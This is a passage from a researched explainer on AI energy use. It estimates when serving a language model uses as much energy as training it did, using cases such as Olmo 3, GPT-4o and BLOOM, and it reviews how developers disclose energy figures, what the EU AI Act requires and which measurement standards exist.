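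Serving a model breaks even with training after the model has processed about three times as many tokens as it was trained on. The number of parameters cancels out of the comparison. Olmo 3 was pretrained on 6 trillion tokens, so it would break even at about 18 trillion. That is 45 billion short chats of 400 tokens each, or 1.6 billion reasoning answers of the length ML.ENERGY measured for DeepSeek-R1.

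*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) uses a rougher rule, in which deployment overtakes pretraining once a model has generated as many tokens as it was trained on. For a model like GPT-4, Ord assumes 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer, which puts the break-even point at 10 billion answers. Ord notes that the formula leaves out the exact coefficients. Counting six operations per parameter for each training token and two for each generated token raises the break-even point to 30 billion answers.

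Both versions count arithmetic operations, but chips also draw power while waiting for data from memory, and they wait more when generating answers than in training. Each operation therefore uses more energy in inference than in training, so the break-even point comes sooner in energy than in arithmetic.

Pretraining Olmo 3 32B took about 1.15 × 10²⁴ operations and 1.05 million GPU-hours, so each H100 averaged about 31% of its peak speed. Epoch AI's rough figure for inference is 10%. If the chips draw similar power in both cases, each operation uses about three times as much energy in inference. This offsets the difference in computation, since training needs about three times as many operations per token. On these figures, Ord's one-to-one rule is a fair approximation for energy, although it is too low for computation.

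When serving is less efficient, its total energy use overtakes that of training much sooner. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), a paper on how to choose a model's size, assumes that chip utilization is 50 times lower when generating output than in training. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) estimates that a 7-billion-parameter model uses 0.68 joules per token, based on GPU power readings taken while the model ran through test questions. Pretraining the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took only about 0.09 joules of GPU energy per token.

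| Basis | Inference tokens per training token at break-even |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic alone | 3 |
| Chips at 31% of peak speed in training, 10% in inference | about 1 |
| GPU energy per token, 7-billion-parameter models | about 0.13 |
| Chips 50 times less well used in inference | 0.06 |

The third row compares different models on different equipment. The second and fourth rows assume equal power, although a waiting chip draws somewhat less than a busy one. A service with large batches should be near the top of the table, and one that handles a few requests at a time should be near the bottom. Input tokens take less energy than output tokens, so it takes more of them to reach the break-even point.

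### Training a smaller model for longer

Developers can move the break-even point. Many once trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that gives the best model for a fixed amount of training computation. This rule of thumb is named after Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model. A developer who expects heavy use can instead train a smaller model on more text, which takes more energy in training but less for each query.

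*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* gives the example of a developer who wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects 1.5 billion requests. Training a 16-billion-parameter model on 3.35 trillion tokens instead lowers the total cost of training and serving by 17%. By the operation counts above, the smaller model takes about three times as much computation to train and about half as much per token to run. Its break-even point is therefore about 10 trillion tokens, compared with about 1.8 trillion for the larger model. A later break-even point can result from choosing the model with the lower total cost.

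The break-even calculation for fine-tuned models also applies to distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* reports that a 13-billion-parameter model uses 1.44 joules per token at inference, 0.76 more than a 7-billion-parameter one. With that saving per token, the smaller model needs about 4.7 billion tokens to recover each extra 1,000 kWh of training. In these tests, however, the distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.78 for quality against 0.99 for the ordinary 13-billion-parameter one, so it was not a full substitute.

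### A popular chatbot

GPT-4o is a useful example because Epoch AI has published estimates for both its training and its use. Epoch AI puts its training at between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ operations. If each operation took as much energy as in Olmo 3 32B's pretraining, training GPT-4o would have used between 12 and 62 GWh. The table uses 30 GWh for training, Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 Wh per query, and an assumed one billion queries a day. For comparison, Luccioni and colleagues estimate that Google Translate handled about a billion queries a day in 2016.

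With these inputs, serving uses 0.3 GWh a day, and its total energy use exceeds that of training after 100 days. The last column shows the training energy divided by the number of prompts in the first year.

| Input changed | Days to break even | Training energy per prompt after a year (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.08 |
| Training: 12 GWh | 40 | 0.03 |
| Training: 62 GWh | 207 | 0.17 |
| Development runs included, at Olmo 3's ratio (5.6 times the final run) | 560 | 0.46 |
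| Development runs included, at OpenAI's 2024 ratio (10 times) | 1,000 | 0.82 |
| 0.7 Wh per prompt, the mean in the Microsoft study | 43 | 0.08 |
| 3.91 Wh per prompt, the Microsoft study's median for long reasoning | 8 | 0.08 |
| 195 million prompts a day, de Vries's figure for ChatGPT in 2023 | 513 | 0.42 |

Of the training inputs, development runs change the result most. Without them, training energy spread over a year of prompts adds about a quarter to the energy of each prompt. Including them at OpenAI's ratio more than doubles the energy per prompt. That ratio is an upper limit for one model because it covers all of the company's research.

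The real break-even point could also come much sooner than the table suggests. If OpenAI had an average of 1.2 GW of computing capacity in 2025 and used half of it to serve customers, as Epoch AI's estimates imply, serving used up to 14 GWh a day at full power. A billion prompts at 0.3 Wh each account for only about 2% of that. More traffic, longer answers, agents, images, video and idle servers could all help explain the difference. At that rate, serving would match GPT-4o's 30 GWh of training energy in a little over two days, but the daily figure covers all of OpenAI's models, so it doesn't give the break-even point for any one of them.

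The more energy a model's training used, the more the model must be used before serving matches it. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, Epoch AI estimates that training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. With the same power assumptions as for Grok 4, that is about 110 to 510 GWh. At a billion prompts a day and 0.3 Wh each, serving would take between one and nearly five years to use as much energy. A larger model would use more energy per prompt and so reach that point sooner, but a company may replace it within a year.

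Outside estimates for newer models are too rough to show when serving overtakes training. *Transparent Screening for LLM Inference and Training Impacts* (Pachot and Petit, 2026) estimates 102 GWh for training GPT-5.2 and 2.79 Wh per request, so serving would overtake training after about 36 billion requests. The paper presents these figures as order-of-magnitude estimates for comparing models. Its method scales up from a few published cases, using each model's assumed size and, where nothing better is available, 20 training tokens per parameter. For training Llama 3.1 70B, the method gives 0.16 GWh, but the 7.0 million GPU-hours that Meta reports come to about 4.9 GWh at the chips' rated power, about 30 times as much.

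### A model with few users

Serving a little-used model may never use as much energy as training it did. In the 18-day test described earlier, BLOOM's server used about 51 kWh a day. At that rate, it would take about 23 years to use the 433 MWh that the final training run used, far longer than the chips or the model are likely to remain in service.

About three-quarters of that energy went on keeping the model loaded, so a server that received no requests would have used as much energy as the training run after about 31 years. For a quiet service, energy use depends more on how many days the server is on than on how many queries it receives. A company can avoid this idle energy by switching the server off or loading other models onto it, but serving the model would then take even longer to use as much energy as training it did.

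### Mistral's combined figure

A developer could settle the question for its own model by publishing separate figures for training and use. Mistral came close in 2025 with a life-cycle assessment of Mistral Large 2, but it reports only a combined total of 20,400 tonnes of CO2e for training and 18 months of use.

Mistral's other figure, 1.14 g for a 400-token answer, gives a rough upper limit on the number of answers. If it covers the same equipment as the total, and if training had emitted nothing, 20.4 kilotonnes would correspond to about 18 billion answers, or 33 million a day. If training accounted for half the total, there would have been about 9 billion answers, or 16 million a day, and use would have emitted as much as training. Readers can't tell whether use reached that level without the number of answers or the split between training and use.

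### Why company-wide shares disagree

Claims that inference accounts for most of AI's energy often rest on company-wide figures, which vary widely. Patterson and colleagues measured Google's machine-learning energy during one week in April in 2019, 2020 and 2021. Each time, about three-fifths went to inference and two-fifths to training. The measurement covered research, development and testing as well as finished products. It may overstate inference, because the researchers counted all use of certain software libraries on ordinary processors, including some use unrelated to machine learning.

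Luccioni and colleagues cite two other figures. In a 2021 publication, Meta attributed about one-third of its machine-learning carbon footprint to inference. The rest included data storage and management as well as training, so inference could still have emitted as much as training. Amazon Web Services put inference at 80% to 90% of demand for machine-learning computing in the cloud. People often attribute a similar figure to the chip maker Nvidia.

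The AWS figure measures demand for computing, not energy or carbon. Many cloud customers run models that someone else trained, so their bills include inference but not training. A figure of 90% can be correct for these customers and still be a poor guide to inference's share at OpenAI or Google, which train their own models.

Recent financial figures show that companies that develop leading models spend more on computing for research and development, which includes training, than on computing to serve customers. The table compares the two.

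| Company and period | Research (US dollars) | Serving (US dollars) | Serving's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 5 billion | 1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 (payments to Microsoft) | 10.59 billion | 6.05 billion | 36% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.1 billion | 2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 142 million | 38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | 183 million | 9 million | 5% |

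The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from the companies' stock-market filings, which Epoch AI compiled. Epoch AI inferred the Anthropic figures from press reports and calls them somewhat speculative. A later filing by Anthropic shows a similar pattern. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers.

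The 2024 figures for OpenAI leave out the computing that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products, so serving's true share was higher. The 2025 payments cover only one supplier. They come from Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, which interprets the research payments as mostly the cost of training. TechSpot gives wider totals of $19.18 billion for research and development and $7.5 billion for cost of revenue, but these are less useful for comparing computing because such budgets normally include salaries. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divides its computing roughly evenly, which would give serving a larger share than any of these figures.

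Spending is also an imperfect guide to energy, because a company pays for a chip whether it is busy or idle, and serving leaves more chips idle. Smith and colleagues' assumptions imply that a server draws an average of 6.6 kW in training and 3.2 kW in inference. At those rates, the 36% of OpenAI's 2025 spending that went on serving would account for only about 22% of the energy. But research includes inference too. A quarter of Olmo 3's energy went on generating data and practice attempts. If the same share of OpenAI's research computing did, inference of all kinds would make up about half of the 2025 spending.

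### One model and the whole company

Serving a generation of models can cost more than its final training run, even when the company spends more on research than on serving that generation. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 and the models sold alongside it brought in about $6 billion in revenue, with a margin of 30% after inference costs, so inference cost about $4.2 billion. The final training run almost certainly cost much less. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5 took less training computation than GPT-4.5, whose final run would have cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion, using the chip numbers and prices in Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI's projected spending on research computing in 2025 was about $9 billion, roughly twice the cost of serving the GPT-5 group.

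The company was already paying for experiments and for the next models while it served the current ones. Suppose that a model takes 100 GWh to train and uses 200 GWh in its time on the market. Inference makes up two-thirds of that model's total. The table shows inference's share of the company's energy over the same period, depending on what else the company does. (All the numbers are invented.)

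| Research while the model is in service | Serving (GWh) | Research (GWh) | Serving's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run for an equally large successor | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| The same, with experiments that use three times as much as the final run | 200 | 400 | 33% |
| The same, for a successor that takes twice as much energy | 200 | 800 | 20% |

In every row, serving the current model has used twice as much energy as training it did. Including experiments cuts serving's share of the company-wide total by half, and the share falls further when each new model takes more energy to train than the last.

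Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been roughly tripling each year. If successive models stopped growing, the invented company would move from the last row to the second, and inference's share would rise from 20% to 33% even if the number of queries stayed the same. If the company also stopped developing new models, inference would soon account for nearly all of its energy use.

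## What must a claim state, and who has to state it?

A reader needs about nine facts to check a claim about a model's energy use or carbon emissions, and no law requires companies to publish them all. Developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU must document the energy their models consume, but only regulators can see the figures.

### The nine facts

The table lists the nine facts and fills them in for two claims. The first, from Morrison and colleagues, is that pretraining Olmo 3 32B used 1,423 MWh. The second, from a 2026 paper by Ebert and colleagues, is that ChatGPT's annual energy use could equal that of over a million average American homes.

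| Fact | Olmo 3 claim | ChatGPT claim |
|---|---|---|
| Model, version and settings | Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | GPT-5 for the energy, all of ChatGPT for the number of requests |
| Stage | Pretraining only | Use only |
| System boundary | Chips, rest of the computing equipment, cooling | Missing |
| Hardware | H100 chips | Missing |
| Place and date | Texas; model released in 2025 | No place; 2025 |
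| Accounting rule, for carbon | The local utility's carbon intensity | Not needed for energy |
| Unit of use | One training run | A 1,000-token prompt, scaled up to a year of requests |
| Mean or median | Not needed for a single run | Mean |
| Measured or estimated | Chip power measured, the rest estimated | Estimated by outsiders |

For the last row, it also matters who did the measuring. *Beyond PUE* (2026), a proposal for auditing data centres, grades figures as verified, self-reported, estimated or unavailable. Google's 0.24 Wh for a median Gemini prompt is self-reported, because no outsider has confirmed Google's measurements. Independent readings help the public only if they are published. In DeKalb, Illinois, city staff read the water meter at Meta's data centre, but the public can see only the annual figure that Meta reports.

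### Rewriting the ChatGPT claim

News articles often make household comparisons like this one. Luccioni and colleagues sampled 100 articles about ChatGPT's energy use and found that 22% gave precise figures other than the old 3 Wh estimate, with comparisons to American households or light bulbs.

Ebert and colleagues give their inputs, so anyone can repeat the calculation. They take an outside estimate of 18 Wh for a GPT-5 prompt of 1,000 tokens and a reported 2.5 billion ChatGPT requests a day:

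18 Wh × 2.5 billion × 365 ≈ 16.4 TWh a year (a terawatt-hour, or TWh, is 1,000 GWh)

An average American home uses about 10,500 kWh a year, so this would supply about 1.6 million homes. The weakness in this calculation is that it applies the estimate for one kind of prompt to every request. Even a total of one million homes would require an average of about 11.5 Wh per request, nearly three times the Microsoft study's median for long reasoning queries.

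The total also looks too high for the computing capacity that OpenAI had. It comes to 45 GWh a day. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.9 GW, which could use at most about 46 GWh a day, so almost nothing would have been left for research. Ebert and colleagues warn that their figures rely on third-party estimates and proxies.

A more specific version would read:

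In 2025, ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion requests a day. OpenAI's chief executive said the average request used 0.34 Wh, but he didn't explain his method. At that rate, answering a year's requests would take about 0.3 TWh, as much electricity as 30,000 average American homes use in a year. If each request instead used 18 Wh, an outside estimate for a 1,000-token GPT-5 prompt, the total would equal the annual use of 1.6 million homes. Neither estimate includes training.

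The new version is less striking, but it shows that the answer depends almost entirely on energy per request, and the two estimates of that figure differ by a factor of 53.

### How much developers disclose

In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni and colleagues examined 754 notable models released between 2010 and early 2025. They counted a disclosure as direct if the developer reported energy use or emissions, even as a rough estimate from the chips' rated power. They counted it as indirect if the developer published the amount of computing used in training, or the model file, which let outsiders estimate these themselves.

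From 2010 to 2018, no developer disclosed energy or emissions directly, and 17% of models had an indirect disclosure. Direct disclosure peaked in 2022, at 10% of that year's notable models. It then fell sharply as more developers kept their models proprietary, and by early 2025 most new models had neither kind of disclosure.

Disclosure is also rare when models are weighted by use. OpenRouter is a service through which software developers send requests to many companies' models. Among its 20 most used models in May 2025, 84% of tokens went through models with no disclosure, 14% through models with indirect disclosure and 2% through the only one with direct disclosure, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. These shares may not hold for AI use in general, because OpenRouter's data leave out people who use ChatGPT or Gemini through the companies' own apps. Even for Llama 3.3 70B, the disclosure gives little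 information about the energy of using the model, because Meta's figures for its Llama models cover training.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, disclosed nothing about the energy use, water use or carbon emissions from building their main model. Only IBM and Writer, which both sell AI to businesses, gave energy figures. Meta gave only emissions figures.

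The Index's environmental questions cover only the final training run, so Google got no credit for publishing a per-prompt figure for Gemini. Wan and colleagues consider per-prompt figures incomplete because outsiders would also need the number of prompts to calculate a total, and most companies don't publish it.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but part of the drop comes from a harder test, with 55 new questions and stricter criteria for some of the others. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, offers clearer evidence of a decline because it reported the energy use and emissions of training in 2024 but neither in 2025. Its 2024 figures were 570,000 to 760,000 kWh and 2 to 300 tonnes of CO2e, and the emissions range is wide enough to cover both nearly carbon-free electricity and the average American grid.

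The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to the Index's own page (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). In mid-2026, the December 2025 edition was still the latest on that page.

Large technology companies publish more about their business as a whole. Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* reported in July 2026 that Microsoft had begun publishing power and water figures for individual data centre locations, while Amazon still did not disclose its total electricity use. Raimonde and Maxwell (2026) reported in *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* that OpenAI and Anthropic had published no company-wide emissions figures by August. Company totals can't show how much energy any one model uses.

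### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes the model's known or estimated energy consumption. According to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page by the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, a developer that doesn't know how much energy a model consumed can base the figure on the computing resources used. The rules for general-purpose models already apply, but developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models launched before August 2, 2025.

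Ebert and colleagues point out that this documentation goes only to authorities, which must keep it confidential, so the public, including researchers and campaign groups, has no access to it.

Accounts differ on whether the duty covers inference. Ebert and colleagues say it does not, because the Act never mentions inference and the relevant provision concerns the "process for development". MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026), a legal news summary, says the duty covers both training and operations. The narrower reading fits the text that Ebert and colleagues cite better.

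The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a 2025 guide to complying with the Act, asks developers to document the amount of computing used for inference as well, but not the energy. Most major AI companies have signed it, but it is voluntary, and they can leave at any time and show compliance another way.

In October 2025, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the EU Ombudsman that the Code contradicts the Act by exempting companies that lack energy data (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). The complaint has some merit, because the Act already lets developers who lack energy data estimate it from the computing used. The Ombudswoman has asked the European Commission for more clarity (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

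Companies that fine-tune someone else's model usually don't have to document the energy used for fine-tuning, because they rarely pass the one-third threshold that would give them a developer's duties. If they do pass it, the Act's preamble limits those duties to the modification, so they don't have to account for the base model's energy again.

In 2026, the Commission also issued a regulation on how it will evaluate general-purpose models, and from April to May it consulted developers on how to measure AI's energy use. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* says the consultation covered both training and inference and could lead to an energy and emissions label for AI. However, MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* says the AI Act provides no legal basis for a label.

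Ebert and colleagues want the EU to go further and make companies publish figures for inference. Each company would report the yearly energy use, carbon emissions and water use of each AI system, along with the number of queries, how widely energy use varies between queries, and the share of answers served from a cache. A single yearly total would be easy to compare across companies but hard for outsiders to verify, so they also ask for the details behind it.

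Of the ten jurisdictions in Ebert and colleagues' comparison, only the EU has disclosure rules for individual models. Other rules mostly apply to data centres or whole companies. EU data centres of 500 kW or more, for example, report to a database that publishes only aggregate figures. A data centre running simple search software and one running reasoning models could report the same emissions, even though they use very different amounts of energy per query.

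California's SB 253 applies to companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that do business in the state. From November 2026, it was due to require them to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy. Raimonde and Maxwell note that OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from other companies, so the two companies may be able to class most of their emissions as supply-chain emissions. California expects to require companies to report those only from 2027. None of these rules requires a breakdown by model.

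### Measurement standards

The available standards differ in which stages they cover and in how much they prescribe.

| Standard or guidance | Coverage |
|---|---|
| AFNOR SPEC 2314 (France) | Seven phases: data, design, training, validation, deployment, use and end of life |
| Software Carbon Intensity for AI (Green Software Foundation) | Separate scores for providers, who build AI systems, and consumers, who run them |
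| ISO/IEC TR 20226 (2025) | Ways to measure and report the environmental impacts of AI and data centres |
| ITU-T L.1480 | Emissions that a digital technology helps to avoid elsewhere |
| Planned EU standards under the AI Act | The full life cycle of AI systems and general-purpose models |

AFNOR, the French standards body, also asks for reporting on several kinds of environmental impact, including climate change, water use and the depletion of minerals. Léobet and colleagues followed its framework for the Lucie 7B model but covered only the phases from data to validation, leaving use for a later report. A study can therefore follow a full life-cycle framework and still omit the energy used to answer queries, so readers need to know which phases its figure includes.

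The Green Software Foundation, an industry-backed non-profit, bases its AI measure on a general score for software:

Score = (energy × carbon intensity + embodied emissions) ÷ units of use

Two scores are comparable only if they use the same system boundary and the same unit, which could be a token, a query or a user.

The ISO document is a technical report, which gives guidance without setting requirements. ISO also has standards for managing AI systems and assessing their impacts, ISO/IEC 42001 and 42005. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) published a report in 2025 on assessing AI's environmental impact. Unlike the rest of the table, the ITU's L.1480 standard covers claims that a technology reduces emissions, which require a comparison with what would have happened without it.

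The AI Act requires the Commission to request standards for saving energy and other resources, and to report on progress by August 2, 2028. The Green Software Foundation notes that until those standards exist, the Act specifies no method of measurement. Two developers could therefore document very different figures for identical training runs.

### Why companies withhold figures

One reason is that companies are reluctant to share details with rivals, Boris Gamazaychikov of Sustainable AI Group told Axios. Critics of mandatory disclosure might add that energy figures could reveal how a company runs its models. Ebert and colleagues reply that energy per query wouldn't reveal this because it depends on too many unknowns, including the model's size, how many requests the company processes together and how it caches answers.

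Their reply is weaker for training. A rival who learned that pretraining a model took ten times as much energy as pretraining Olmo 3 32B, on similar chips, could guess that it took roughly ten times as many operations. But outsiders such as Epoch AI already publish such estimates, and a company could reveal less by rounding its figure.

Companies also worry about misleading comparisons. Google does not publish a company-wide figure for water efficiency, arguing that a global average would hide its efforts to manage local risks. Kara Hurst, Amazon's chief sustainability officer, told Axios that she would like a single standard that works across companies.

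But withholding figures doesn't prevent bad comparisons, because other people make their own estimates. The Regulatory Review's *Why Responsible AI Growth Depends on Industry Transparency* describes how Michael Vandenbergh, Ethan Thorpe and Jonathan Gilligan of Vanderbilt University tested four online footprint calculators. For the same model, the highest estimate was 58 times the lowest. Luccioni and colleagues argue that exaggerated estimates also harm AI developers and make them even less willing to disclose figures.

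Outsiders can at least label their estimates clearly. Pachot and Petit, for example, estimate that a standard request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 uses 2.99 Wh, and they describe this as a screening estimate, not a measurement. They define the request as 1,000 input and 550 output tokens, exclude training and manufacturing, and calculate low, central and high values. The estimate may still be far off, but readers can see which assumptions to question.

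Some developers may not have the data because they rent their computing, so the Transparency Index gives credit to a company that names the supplier holding the information. But renting doesn't always prevent disclosure. Morrison and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on a cluster hosted by another company, Cirrascale, and got the PUE and carbon intensity from Cirrascale and its electricity supplier.

Reporting also takes work. Wan and colleagues say one company declined to take part in the Index because its team was too busy. Another said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, but the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on business customers.

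Morrison and colleagues say their breakdown of Olmo 3 proves that detailed reporting is feasible, even for a project with many stages and several finished models. They work closely with a non-profit that publishes its methods, so they had fewer commercial secrets to protect than OpenAI or Google would. But IBM, a commercial developer, has also broken down the cost of its Granite 3 8B model, which it put at $10 million. It attributed $4 million to processing data and $2 million each to searching for good settings, the final pretraining run, and post-training with its experiments. A company that can divide its spending this way could probably divide its energy use too, at least roughly.

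Morrison and colleagues suggest that developers unwilling to publish that much should at least state the resources used in the whole development as a multiple of those used in the final training run. They also ask developers to publish their data centres' PUE, cooling method and sources of electricity, and ask chip makers to publish the emissions from manufacturing.

Many companies have little reason to do even this. Todd Cort, who lectures on sustainability at Yale, asked Raimonde and Maxwell what incentive a company has to discuss a risk when neither the law nor its shareholders require it. Vandenbergh and his co-authors hope that developers of efficient models will publish figures to attract customers, which might push others to follow. Gamazaychikov expects pressure from corporate customers to achieve more than regulation soon, though his firm advises companies on AI's environmental impact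 and would benefit from that pressure.
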